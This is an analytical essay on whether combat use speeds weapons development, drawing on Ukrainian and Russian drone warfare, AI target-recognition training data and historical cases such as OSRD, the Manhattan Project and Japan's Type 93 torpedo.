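The side that thinks of an improvement first does not always gain the most from it. Ukraine was early to try fibre-optic drones but struggled to produce them in quantity. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russia saw the technology and began large-scale production in November 2024. By 2025, Russian factories were making at least 6,000 a month of a single model, according to Euronews (2026). Russia did something similar with the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran supplied at first. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes how Russia moved production home and changed its tactics to avoid Ukrainian countermeasures. The Strategist cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that puts production at up to 2,700 a month. In September 2025, Russia launched 805 Shaheds and decoys in one attack.

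Russia's strength is choosing a few things that work and making them in large numbers. The Strategist connects this with the appointment of an economist, Andrei Belousov, as defence minister in 2024. Ukraine's decentralised system has been better at producing new designs than at mass-producing them. The Snake Island Institute found that front-line workshops lack the resources for mass production. Bureaucracy can also delay finished designs. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies military technology, told The Strategist that a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months to certify, although the charity had written the certification criteria itself.

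A countermeasure that only a few brigades have leaves most of the front unprotected, so the length of the cycle depends on factories and budgets as well as on how fast engineers learn. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce. More information from the front would not get the rest built, because the government lacks the money.

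## Combat data as training material for military AI

To put a new jammer along the whole front, a government has to build thousands of them, but it can copy a software fix to every suitable drone at almost no cost. Much of the newest drone software learns from recorded examples, and the war in Ukraine produces enormous numbers of them. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that Ukraine opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to allied governments and companies in March 2026, and that it adds more than five terabytes a day.

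In Coastal Command, scientists read reports of attacks and worked out what to change. With machine learning, combat recordings shape the weapon's behaviour more directly, although people still have to select and label them and check the result. The recordings can also come from a different weapon, or from no weapon at all. This matters for premise 4, the claim that restricting a weapon's use would cut off the information that improves it.

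### From video to a recognition model

A team that wants software to find tanks in drone video first has to collect footage with tanks in it. A well-documented example is Avengers, a group of Ukrainian volunteers that began this work in 2022 and later joined the defence ministry's Delta project, which runs a digital map of the battlefield for Ukrainian commanders. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the group did this.

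People label the footage by marking each vehicle in a frame and naming its type. This takes so much labour that the ministry relied on volunteers and private companies. The Avengers team wrote common rules on matters such as picture resolution and season to keep labelling consistent between people. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the labelled collection at 5 million frames. At 30 frames a second, two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames, or about 43,000 for every labelled one. Most of the unlabelled frames would add little, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but the comparison suggests that labelling limits the process more than the supply of video does.

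The model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns the pixels of a frame into a guess about where the tanks are. During training, a program compares each guess with the human label, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Because nobody gives the model a definition of a tank, it learns whatever patterns go with the label, including accidental ones. If every tank in the training footage stood on churned mud, the model may treat mud as a sign of a tank. The Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for all footage. Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit in a drone.

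The Avengers team then tests the model on a separate collection of footage that does not overlap with the training material. If the team split the frames at random, a test frame might come a thirtieth of a second after a training frame, and the model could score well by memorising the scene. For a given type of tank, the test collection includes different paint colours and examples under camouflage, in bushes or behind anti-drone netting.

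A model that passes can run at a headquarters, where it scans live video and directs analysts to the busiest streams. It can also run on the drone, where it helps the pilot find a target or takes over steering at the end of the flight.

Combat use exposes new mistakes, which analysts can label and add to the next round of training. They can collect false alarms easily, because the software flags them, but they learn of a missed tank only if somebody else sees it. Correction can be quick when the task is narrow. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that Zvook's engineers need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then update every station remotely.

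### When the battlefield changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, which makes the model less accurate. The Avengers team encountered this problem early in the war. The team had trained its first models on video from fixed cameras beside main roads, while Russian columns were driving across much of Ukraine. After the Russians withdrew from the north, few vehicles passed such cameras, so the team turned to drone video, in which the viewing angle, resolution and apparent size of vehicles varied much more. The road footage and the models trained on it lost much of their value, although nobody had tried to deceive the models.

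Enemies also deliberately change the data a model encounters. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of tanks in the open but only 40 per cent of those under camouflage nets. If a share s of the tanks is under nets, the model finds 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s of all tanks.

| Share of tanks under nets | Share of all tanks that the model finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 100% | 40% |

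The software is the same in every row. If an army measured 85 per cent on last year's footage, its model could miss nearly half of the enemy's tanks this year only because the enemy had bought more nets. Training on new footage of tanks under nets should raise the 40 per cent, at least until the enemy changes the nets.

Other changes are partly accidental. Smoke, fog and snow hide parts of a vehicle and blur its outline. A tank that has lost its turret doesn't match the shape of the intact tanks in the training footage, and a burnt-out wreck may look enough like a working tank to be attacked again. Jamming can break up the video on its way to headquarters, so a model trained on clean recordings receives frozen or smeared pictures. Running the software on the drone avoids the jammed radio link, but smoke can still obscure the target.

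Both armies deploy decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns, which cause false alarms. CSIS lists these among the things that confuse recognition software, but reports in the same study that the software spots decoys that deceive the human eye. Both statements can be true, since a model may learn to reject a decoy it has seen hundreds of times and still mistake a new one for a real weapon.

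### The platforms of 2026

For the first years of the war, most of this material stayed inside the Ukrainian armed forces and a few trusted companies. Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training* that the cabinet adopted a resolution on 12 March 2026 opening the material to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. The data include strike footage, surveillance video and recordings of targets trying to escape, according to DroneXL (2026), and companies may train models on the videos but not keep them. The Avengers Labs platform provides access.

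Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that software trained on this collection processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. These are the developer's own figures, and the detection rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how the targets were counted. If analysts counted the targets they could see, the true rate is lower, since their count leaves out targets that both they and the software missed.

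The ministry also gives no rate of false alarms. If a model is shown 100 real tanks and 100 inflatable ones, and marks 70 of the real tanks and 50 of the decoys as targets, it has detected 70 per cent of the real tanks, but 42 per cent of its alarms are false. An analyst who checks each alarm would lose some time on the false ones, but a weapon that attacked everything the model marked would make 50 mistaken attacks, and in a town some of those might be on civilian vehicles instead of decoys.

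Britain was the first foreign partner to gain access to the platform. The two governments signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August, as the British government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The ministry particularly wanted systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the data. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had not given them access to the system in which it trains its own models. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine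 had also announced a similar partnership with Germany in April.

Brave1 and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, created a second Ukrainian platform, the Dataroom, in January 2026. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, describes its first purpose as helping interceptor drones to find and identify Shahed-type attack drones, and at that time only Ukrainian companies could use it. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that partners train their models on data from a real war and Ukraine gets new autonomous systems sooner in return (quoted in The Insider's *General AI*, 2026).

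Private companies offer footage too. In June, Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, made half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video available for training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). An MIT Technology Review article from September, excerpted in Situational Intelligence's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* (2026), likens the data to a gold mine for the defence sector. The title suggests that the market lacks rules, which would make this trade hard to restrict. Ukraine can close a company's account on Avengers Labs, but nobody can easily take back a video once a buyer has a copy.

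Russia also has a platform where developers can train models on combat video. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, a Ukrainian news report of 12 October, summarises the Russian defence ministry's announcement. The platform offers video of FPV drones, other multi-rotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft, and a deputy minister said that more than 40 organisations had joined. The ministry has also written a standard scheme for classifying the data. The service checks the results developers upload for completeness and format, but these checks do not show whether a model recognises objects correctly.

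CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Mushtra-E, a system from the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt that can retrain recognition models at an airbase or with a unit in the field, using only video from the unit's own drones. This would help against an enemy that changes its camouflage every few weeks. But Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021 without any confirmed use of one in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Mushtra-E therefore suggests that Russian engineers see a need for retraining in the field, but it is weaker evidence that Russian units can do it.

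### How much does terminal guidance help?

A 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that units often need only one or two such drones per target instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 per cent.

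The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so its success rates are best read as estimates from people who buy, use or sell the technology. The rates also rely on a loose standard of accuracy, because the forces expected a strike to land within a reasonable radius rather than on a chosen point of the target.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting figure. CSIS describes a three- or fourfold increase, which matches a starting rate of 20 per cent but not 10 per cent. RUSI's February 2025 estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets implies a starting rate of 20 to 40 per cent.

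| Success rate without guidance | Gain if guided drones succeed 70% of the time | Gain if they succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times | 8 times |
| 20% | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| 40% | 1.75 times | 2 times |

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that crashes or loses its signal before the pilot has found a target. Suppose that 100 guided drones take off, 40 fail before that point, and the software guides 45 of the other 60 to their targets. The success rate is 75 per cent of attacks but 45 per cent of launches. A manufacturer could honestly quote the first figure, but a commander needs the second to decide how many drones to order.

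Guided drones were also scarce, so they may not have gone to typical users. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when its industry built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. If the best pilots received them, some of the improvement is due to the pilots' skill. But units may have saved them for heavily jammed sectors, where any drone does badly, in which case the figures understate the benefit. A fair trial would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same pilots and count every launch. This would be possible even in wartime, since commanders already have to decide who gets guided drones.

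Even without such a trial, it is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance helps, because jamming often cuts the pilot's signal during the final approach and the software doesn't need that signal. The improvement could be anywhere from less than twofold to severalfold.

Outsiders cannot easily produce a better figure, because it is hard to tell from a video whether software or a person was steering. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, said in an interview that an AI feature takes over during the final approach. Its manufacturer has also credited it with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in footage of such a strike looked more like a human pilot's. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, recommends distinguishing drones that use AI for narrow functions, such as locking onto a target,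 from drones that AI runs entirely. Reports that call both "AI drones" make the technology sound more advanced than it is.

### Old footage and other wars

Combat footage loses value as the enemy changes. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, as saying that Ukraine's advantage lies in "constant updating". Western developers, by contrast, work with satellite images, film of terrain and mock-up targets. Fairlamb has a financial interest in this view, but the example of the camouflage nets makes it plausible, because an archive of two million hours may contain very little footage of a disguise the enemy adopted last month.

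Britain's access is less valuable for the same reason. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A delay of a few days would hardly matter for recognising a tank, but a delay of several months could leave British companies training AI to counter tactics that the Russians had already abandoned. Neither government has published the length of the delay.

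Footage from one war may also be a poor guide to another. Ukraine's video mostly shows Russian equipment among open fields and tree lines, with snow in winter. A model trained on it would have few examples of deserts or jungles and none of Chinese landing craft. Experience from one war has failed to transfer to another before. The American company Skydio designed an early military drone, the X2, to US requirements written in the early 2010s with wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. US opponents in those wars had little electronic warfare equipment, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and damaged Skydio's reputation, according to CSIS. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years, which helped them design a drone that resisted jamming.

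The X2 failed because of its radio, but a recognition model can fail in the same way if its designers assume the next enemy will resemble the last. Labelling rules, testing methods and the software for tracking a moving object should transfer better, because they do not depend much on who the enemy is. Skydio's tracking software, for example, began in 2014 in consumer drones, which used it to follow athletes.

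### Learning without autonomous attacks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Banning such weapons would have little effect on most of the data described so far. Reconnaissance drones and human pilots record tanks, decoys and fleeing vehicles whether or not machines are allowed to attack on their own, and microphones on poles also collect data. Premise 4 is therefore mostly false for recognition software.

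The ministry's account of Avengers Labs describes two common uses for the models. In one, an operator chooses a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end of the flight. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts according to its mission. A ban on autonomous attack would affect the second use but probably leave the first legal. Both rely on models trained on the same frames, so video from each human-directed strike could still be used to improve autonomous systems.

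Military AI also draws on civilian work. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reports on a Ukrainian company that used to make home pet cameras and now fits FPV drones with image recognition. In Russia, the AI feature that the Lancet operator described has nearly the same name as the manufacturer's civilian software, which is used to inspect energy facilities and look for wildfires. CSIS concludes that the two are probably the same system. If so, data from wildfire-monitoring flights can help improve the attack drone's software.

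A military could go further without breaking a ban by running target-selection software during piloted missions but not letting it attack anything. It could record what the software would have attacked and compare this with what the pilot did. Each difference would show engineers either a mistake by the software or something the pilot had overlooked. Over thousands of such flights, they would learn a great deal about how often the software confuses a bus with a troop carrier.

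Some failures would still stay hidden, because pilots correct small errors before they become large ones, often without reporting them. If an attack has four independent steps (navigating, finding a target, identifying it and steering onto it) and the software succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). If a pilot rescues half of the failures at each step, each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time and the whole attack about 90 per cent (0.975⁴). Engineers who saw only the results of piloted missions would think the system failed about half as often as it would alone. If the drones recorded every correction, the engineers could make a better estimate, but the steps may not be independent, since smoke that hides a landmark can also hide a target.

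An autonomous drone's mistakes also change what its camera records next. When it takes a wrong turn, it flies over places that no pilot would have chosen, and its training footage may contain nothing like them. Running the software only in the background of a piloted flight would not reveal this distribution shift, because the pilot does not take the wrong turn.

The enemy's behaviour could change too. A painted sheet that fools recognition software gives the enemy a few seconds if a pilot is watching, but it might defeat every autonomous drone that uses the same model. Enemies have much more reason to look for such tricks once autonomous drones are attacking them. Testers can try the tricks they think of but not the ones the enemy has yet to invent, which is the stronger version of premise 1.

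Russia may already be gathering this kind of experience. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to recognise objects and make decisions. The think tank CSIS judges from this and from the drones' behaviour that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Another CSIS paper, *Defining Autonomy*, is more cautious. It says nobody has yet fielded a system that can take a goal and work out the entire mission, though the V2U has come closest. It also describes Russia as "learning from every engagement".

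That last claim is doubtful. A drone that has no link to an operator may send no video home, and its recordings are lost if it explodes on its target. Russian engineers could watch it from another drone or study social media posts, but like Wald's analysts, they would often have no information from the aircraft that failed. An ordinary FPV drone, by contrast, sends its pilot live video until the signal drops. So although fully autonomous attacks can reveal failures that nothing else would, they leave engineers with less evidence of what went wrong on each flight.

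## Progress without battle experience

Russia has kept developing the V2U drone even though its engineers may learn little from many of its attacks. Besides providing combat feedback, war can speed up weapons development because governments spend far more on weapons, hurry their decisions, accept failures that would end a peacetime programme, and relax rules on contracts and testing. If these changes account for the whole increase in speed, premise 2 is false. Premise 3, that a state has no adequate substitute for using a weapon, would be false if armed forces could learn enough from tests, exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

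### What money and urgency can do

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised American civilian science. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in current dollars. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

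OSRD also had other wartime advantages. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe its budget as effectively unrestricted. Its director, Vannevar Bush, could approve urgent requests immediately, and researchers usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. When nobody knew which approach would succeed, the agency often paid for several at once. It also tested some drugs on prisoners, which today's rules would forbid.

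Some of the resulting progress had little to do with how an enemy behaved. To make penicillin cheaply, companies mainly had to learn to grow a mould in large quantities, and the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. The war did influence which problems scientists worked on. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all of its supply of quinine, a malaria drug, and OSRD supported research on more than 14,000 compounds as possible alternatives. But learning that soldiers need a new drug is different from learning how an existing drug or weapon performs in the field.

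To measure the effect of the funding, Gross and Sampat divide American patents by county and field of technology. For each combination, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, they calculate the share of patents from the 1940s that OSRD had funded. They then check whether the combinations with larger shares went on to produce more patents. In simplified form, their equation is

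ln(Pₜ) = βₜ × ln(S) + α + δₜ + ε

Here Pₜ is the number of patents in year t, S is the share that OSRD funded, and βₜ is the effect of the funding. α covers lasting differences between places and fields, δₜ covers anything that changed patenting everywhere in that year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Before the war, heavily and lightly funded combinations of place and field followed the same trend. By 1970, doubling S was associated with about 30 per cent more patents, which corresponds to a β of about 0.38, since 2^0.38 is roughly 1.3.

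This design cannot isolate the effect of combat feedback because S records only who paid. A radar team with an OSRD contract received money, talented colleagues and reports from the front, and its value of S would be the same without the reports. Patents are also a poor measure of what crews learn in combat, since a crew can correct a fault or find a better tactic without patenting anything.

The agency in fact had close links to the front. It sent scientists into the field with new devices because military testers working alone often misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions. Liaison officers carried information between laboratories and the armed forces, but they changed jobs so often that this never worked smoothly. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began where scientists met officers "who knew the problem in the field". Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics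 of Crisis Innovation Policy*, credit the links with "rapid feedback and continual tweaking". In their later paper, they also warn that much of the testimony about OSRD comes from people who ran it and had their own views on post-war science policy.

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists. This is not clear evidence of progress without combat, because Britain was already fighting and shared what it knew with the Americans. In 1940 a British mission brought them the cavity magnetron, the component on which their radar programme depended.

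### The atomic bomb and radar

The atomic bomb is a cleaner case because its developers had no earlier use of a nuclear weapon to learn from. OSRD began funding nuclear fission research in the autumn of 1940. By May 1942 its scientists had five possible ways to make bomb material and could not tell which would work, so their leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five. That December, a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The US Army took over the work in May 1943 and exploded the first bomb in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It dropped a second design, which used uranium, on Hiroshima without first testing it in a full explosion.

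The enemy affected the Manhattan Project mainly by making it urgent, since American officials feared that Germany was building a bomb too. The scientists' questions were about physics and engineering, and German forces could not change the answers. Premise 2 is false for inventions of this kind, because money, talent and haste were enough to develop the bomb.

Gross and Sampat point out that the bomb fitted fairly easily into the way American forces already fought, while radar required trained operators and broader changes. Staff from the main radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visited the front and military bases to explore how commanders could use it. More money could have bought better radar sets, but a set was little help to a commander who was unsure how to use it, as at Savo Island. So premise 2 is more plausible for doctrine than for invention.

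### A torpedo that matured in peacetime

Japan's Type 93 torpedo is the natural comparison with the Mark 14. The Japanese and American navies both developed their torpedoes in peacetime and had not fired them in battle before December 1941. Milford notes in *Imperial Japanese Navy Torpedoes Part II* that the Japanese fought no torpedo actions in the First World War, when other navies learned a good deal about using torpedoes in combat.

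Most torpedoes of the time burned their fuel in compressed air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which takes up space and leaves a trail of bubbles. Pure oxygen could give a torpedo a much longer range and almost no trail, but it tended to explode. Japan began experiments with oxygen-enriched air in 1916 and gave up after a few years. In 1928, Japanese officers at a British torpedo factory reported that two British battleships carried oxygen torpedoes. The Japanese navy resumed its work that year, test-fired a pure-oxygen torpedo in 1933 and adopted it as the Type 93 in 1935. It could travel up to 22 nautical miles, according to Cox, while American ships usually fired theirs from within five.

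The Japanese navy tested the torpedo with live warheads. WW2DB, a website on the history of the war, reports that the navy fired early torpedoes at the cliffs of an island south of Tokyo and later ones at almost any old hulk it could find. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, attributes the reliability of Japanese torpedoes to such trials.

Japan funded this because its war plan depended on torpedoes. Naval treaties had left it with fewer battleships than the United States, so it planned to wear down the American fleet with night attacks before the main battle. It trained for these attacks at night, and Milford reports that it accepted significant casualties to build skill. The US Navy had cut back its realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. A government at peace can therefore have some of the urgency and tolerance of risk associated with war.

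The results were excellent at first. By Milford's count, torpedoes from Japanese surface ships, sometimes together with gunfire, sank 17 Allied cruisers and destroyers in 1942. This is strong evidence against premise 3 as it applies to a torpedo's performance and reliability. The comparison is imperfect because the Type 93 exploded on contact and had no magnetic exploder that could fail. Even so, a difference in combat experience cannot explain why only one of the two navies began the war with a dependable torpedo.

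Live-fire testing still missed some problems. At the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, ten of 43 Type 93s exploded early and none hit, according to Milford. Cox credits the weapon with sinking two Dutch cruisers in the same battle, so Milford's count may cover only part of it. If 23 per cent of torpedoes had exploded early in peacetime trials, ten shots would have had a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one early explosion. Either the trials were too few or something differed in battle. One possible difference is that crews could adjust the exploder's sensitivity, which one officer came to regret, according to WW2DB.

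A hulk also cannot turn away or shoot back. NavWeaps explains that Japan's plan for a decisive battle required 15 per cent of its torpedoes to hit, a rate that depends on how the target's captain reacts. Firing at hulks also did not show how dangerous the torpedoes were to the ships carrying them. Several Japanese cruisers sank after enemy bombs or shells set off their own Type 93s. At Midway, the cruiser Mogami threw its torpedoes overboard and survived heavy bombing, while its sister ship Mikuma kept its torpedoes and sank.

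The greatest change came when American ships got radar and their crews learned to use it. Japanese tactics depended on firing torpedoes before the enemy knew an attack had begun, and radar stopped those tactics from working. Sinkings by Japanese surface-launched torpedoes fell from 17 in 1942 to four in 1943 and one in 1944. Japan was also losing ships, so radar does not account for the whole decline. The torpedo itself had not become any worse. Peacetime work had made it reliable, but could not have prepared Japanese crews for American radar, which hardly existed when they were training.

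### Exercises and simulations

Exercises add a thinking opponent, which live-fire tests lack. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, which opened in the early 1980s, visiting units fight a resident force that practises all year and usually knows the ground better. Lasers replace bullets, and sensors record the hits. The resident force can surprise its visitors with a move nobody planned, so a good exercise reveals a little of what, according to the stronger version of premise 1, only battle can reveal.

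The US Army's National Training Center in California can teach units only a little about how a real enemy will surprise them, because the resident force that plays the enemy must work from what its own side knows. At first it imitated a Soviet regiment as American intelligence understood one. If the Soviet army had developed a jammer that American intelligence didn't know about, units would not have faced it in training. Exercises also leave out much of the fear and physical destruction of battle. They are probably best at teaching forces to coordinate, since a lost message or a late convoy causes trouble in an exercise for the same reasons as in a war.

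Simulations are cheaper still and can cover battles too dangerous to rehearse, but their results depend on their assumptions. Suppose a simulated army fires 50 missiles at ships. Each missile works 90 per cent of the time, and headquarters gives the crew a correct and timely target position 95 per cent of the time. Ignoring the ships' defences, about 43 missiles should hit (50 × 0.9 × 0.95). If the real headquarters would manage this only 60 per cent of the time, the number falls to 27. Repeating the simulation would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the error, because every run would use the same 95 per cent figure.

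In *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, RAND Corporation researcher Heath (2026) makes a similar complaint about studies and wargames of a war over Taiwan. He argues that they treat the number and quality of China's missiles as decisive, so the result would hardly change if another country's forces were firing them. Such wargames can still help estimate how many missiles a fleet could survive, but they cannot show how well an army without combat experience would use those missiles.

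### Learning from other countries' wars

States at peace can also study wars fought by others. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and both sides lost tanks at a rate that alarmed American officers, whose recent experience was in Vietnam. The US Army sent officers to Israel to inspect the battlefields and talk to the commanders. Their findings influenced the Army's 1976 field manual, which stressed how deadly modern anti-tank weapons had become. Many officers thought the manual too defensive, and in 1982 the Army replaced it with a doctrine called AirLand Battle, which put more weight on manoeuvre and on attacking enemy forces far behind the front.

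The Army therefore gained information about tank warfare, without fighting, that it could not have gained in Vietnam. However, it could not test its conclusions in battle, so American officers had to argue over them for years, whereas Israeli commanders who drew a wrong lesson might discover it in the next day's fighting.

Companies in countries at peace can now get combat feedback on their own weapons from the war in Ukraine. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes a Ukrainian programme, begun in July 2025, that invites foreign manufacturers to try their systems in combat. German contractors send software updates directly to the front, and the Patriot's engineers receive data from its interceptions of Russian ballistic missiles. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker than it looks for any weapon that a state can lend or sell to a country at war.

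Ruzic doubts that other countries can copy the whole Ukrainian system. They can place engineers with military units and tie contracts to performance in combat, but they cannot reproduce the threat to national survival that makes Ukrainians tolerate loose regulation and personal danger. If Ruzic is right, much of Ukraine's speed comes from urgency and relaxed rules, which is consistent with the rival to premise 2.

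Ruzic's main comparison is less convincing. Ruzic contrasts Russia's Lancet, a $30,000 to $35,000 attack drone that engineers modify within weeks, with Western programmes that take five to ten years. But the Western example is the Reaper, which costs more than $30 million. Cheap drones are quicker to change than large aircraft whether or not they are used in war, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of combat. A fairer test would compare the Lancet with a small Western drone that has never been used in combat.

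### China's weapons and China's readiness

China is the hardest case for premise 3 because it has built one of the world's most advanced arsenals without fighting a major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Evidence about the quality of its weapons is easy to confuse with evidence about how well its forces would fight.

China has made impressive progress in weapons. *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) ranks the technology of China's submarines and aircraft carriers second only to that of the United States, and puts China ahead in some areas, such as hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in about 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, according to Pentagon figures that Erickson (2025) cites. China commissioned its third aircraft carrier in November 2025, and the Pentagon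 expects it to seek six more by 2035.

Some of this progress may draw on other countries' combat experience, since a state that is catching up can copy designs already proven in battle. Chinese engineers may also learn from customers such as Pakistan, which flew Chinese-built fighters in its clash with India in May 2025. But copying cannot explain the areas where China leads. A country can evidently advance very fast without a war of its own, at least in invention and measured performance.

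It is harder to know how reliable these weapons are. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reports that corruption in procurement led to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. This partly supports the case for substitutes for combat, because investigators found the silo fault in peacetime and China has probably repaired it. But a Chinese general also complained that officials had sent false reports to senior leaders, so outsiders cannot assume that other faults have been found.

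The evidence on China's readiness is much less favourable. The Pentagon judges that limited combat experience, along with a recent reorganisation, would make it harder for China to use cyberattacks and similar methods in a war over Taiwan. It also expects the Chinese services to struggle to coordinate missile strikes and assess the damage quickly. China is trying to close these gaps through large exercises. In 2024, according to the Pentagon, it "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan, partly by practising port closures and strikes on ships (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

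In his 2026 article, Heath blames political control more than a lack of war. Political officers share authority with commanders, party committees must approve major decisions, and troops spend up to 40 per cent of their training time on political instruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, another account of RAND's research, describes a force that cannot delegate authority to leaders able to adapt. If this diagnosis is right, a war might not help much unless the Communist Party also loosened its control. Iraq's army had recently fought Iran for eight years when the American-led coalition routed it in 1991, and Heath attributes its failures largely to similar political controls.

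Heath may be too confident about the outcome of a long war, which nobody has been able to observe. An army that has not fought for decades may disappoint its government, but its opponents also have no recent record to judge it by and may underestimate it. In 1940 American naval intelligence received a good report on Japan's Type 93 torpedo, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than its own. For now, China's record is strong evidence against premise 3 for invention and performance, but the premise remains untested for doctrine and countermeasures.

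### Experience of the wrong war

Recent combat experience is not always an advantage, because the next enemy may fight differently. After 2001 the United States spent almost two decades fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. In *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, Haelig argues that these wars could not test the weapons it was developing for a conflict with a major power. Armed drones, for example, worked well over countries with almost no air defences, but this was little evidence that their successors could survive against an enemy able to jam their signals and shoot them down.

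Haelig finds that the fighting had little visible effect on the pace or direction of major American programmes. In the 2017 budget, the Pentagon requested $72.7 billion for its largest acquisition programmes, about 40 per cent of its total acquisition request, and most of that money was for a kind of war that its forces were not fighting. The Army set up a system in 2006 to collect lessons from combat. Haelig considers it fairly successful, but its lessons were about fighting insurgents.

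This kind of experience may be worse than none if it makes a force overconfident. A unit that has never flown a drone in combat knows that it is guessing about jamming, but one that has flown thousands of successful missions may assume that its radio works. Skydio's designers made the same assumption before their drone reached Ukraine.

### Which weapons gain most from use?

How much combat improves a weapon depends partly on how quickly engineers can change it. In a three-year war, a drone maker that needs six weeks for each revision can complete 26 revisions, a navy that needs a year to alter its torpedoes can do so three times, and a shipyard that needs ten years to produce a new submarine cannot finish one.

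Cost and numbers also matter, because a cheap weapon that soldiers frequently use produces more evidence. Engineers can learn what they need on a test range if a weapon's success depends mostly on physics, but if it depends on how an enemy reacts, they need the enemy or a very good imitation. The table compares five technologies on these points. The last column is a judgement based on the others.

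| Technology | Unit cost | Number of trials in war | Time to redesign | Dependence on enemy behaviour | Likely gain from combat use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Up to millions a year | Weeks | High, because of jamming and interceptors | Very large |
| Air-defence software | Almost nothing to copy, though each missile may cost millions | Dozens or more | Days to months | High, because attackers change their missiles and tactics | Large |
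| Torpedoes | About $10,000 in 1941, millions today | Thousands in the Second World War, few since | Months to years | Low for reliability, high for tactics | Moderate, since live-fire tests can reveal most faults |
| Submarines | Billions | Very few today | A decade or more for a new design | High, because each side tries to hide from the other | Large for tactics, small for design within one war |
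| Nuclear weapons | Hard to separate from the cost of the whole programme | Two, both in 1945 | Years | Low for the explosion, higher for the missile that carries it | Small for the warhead |

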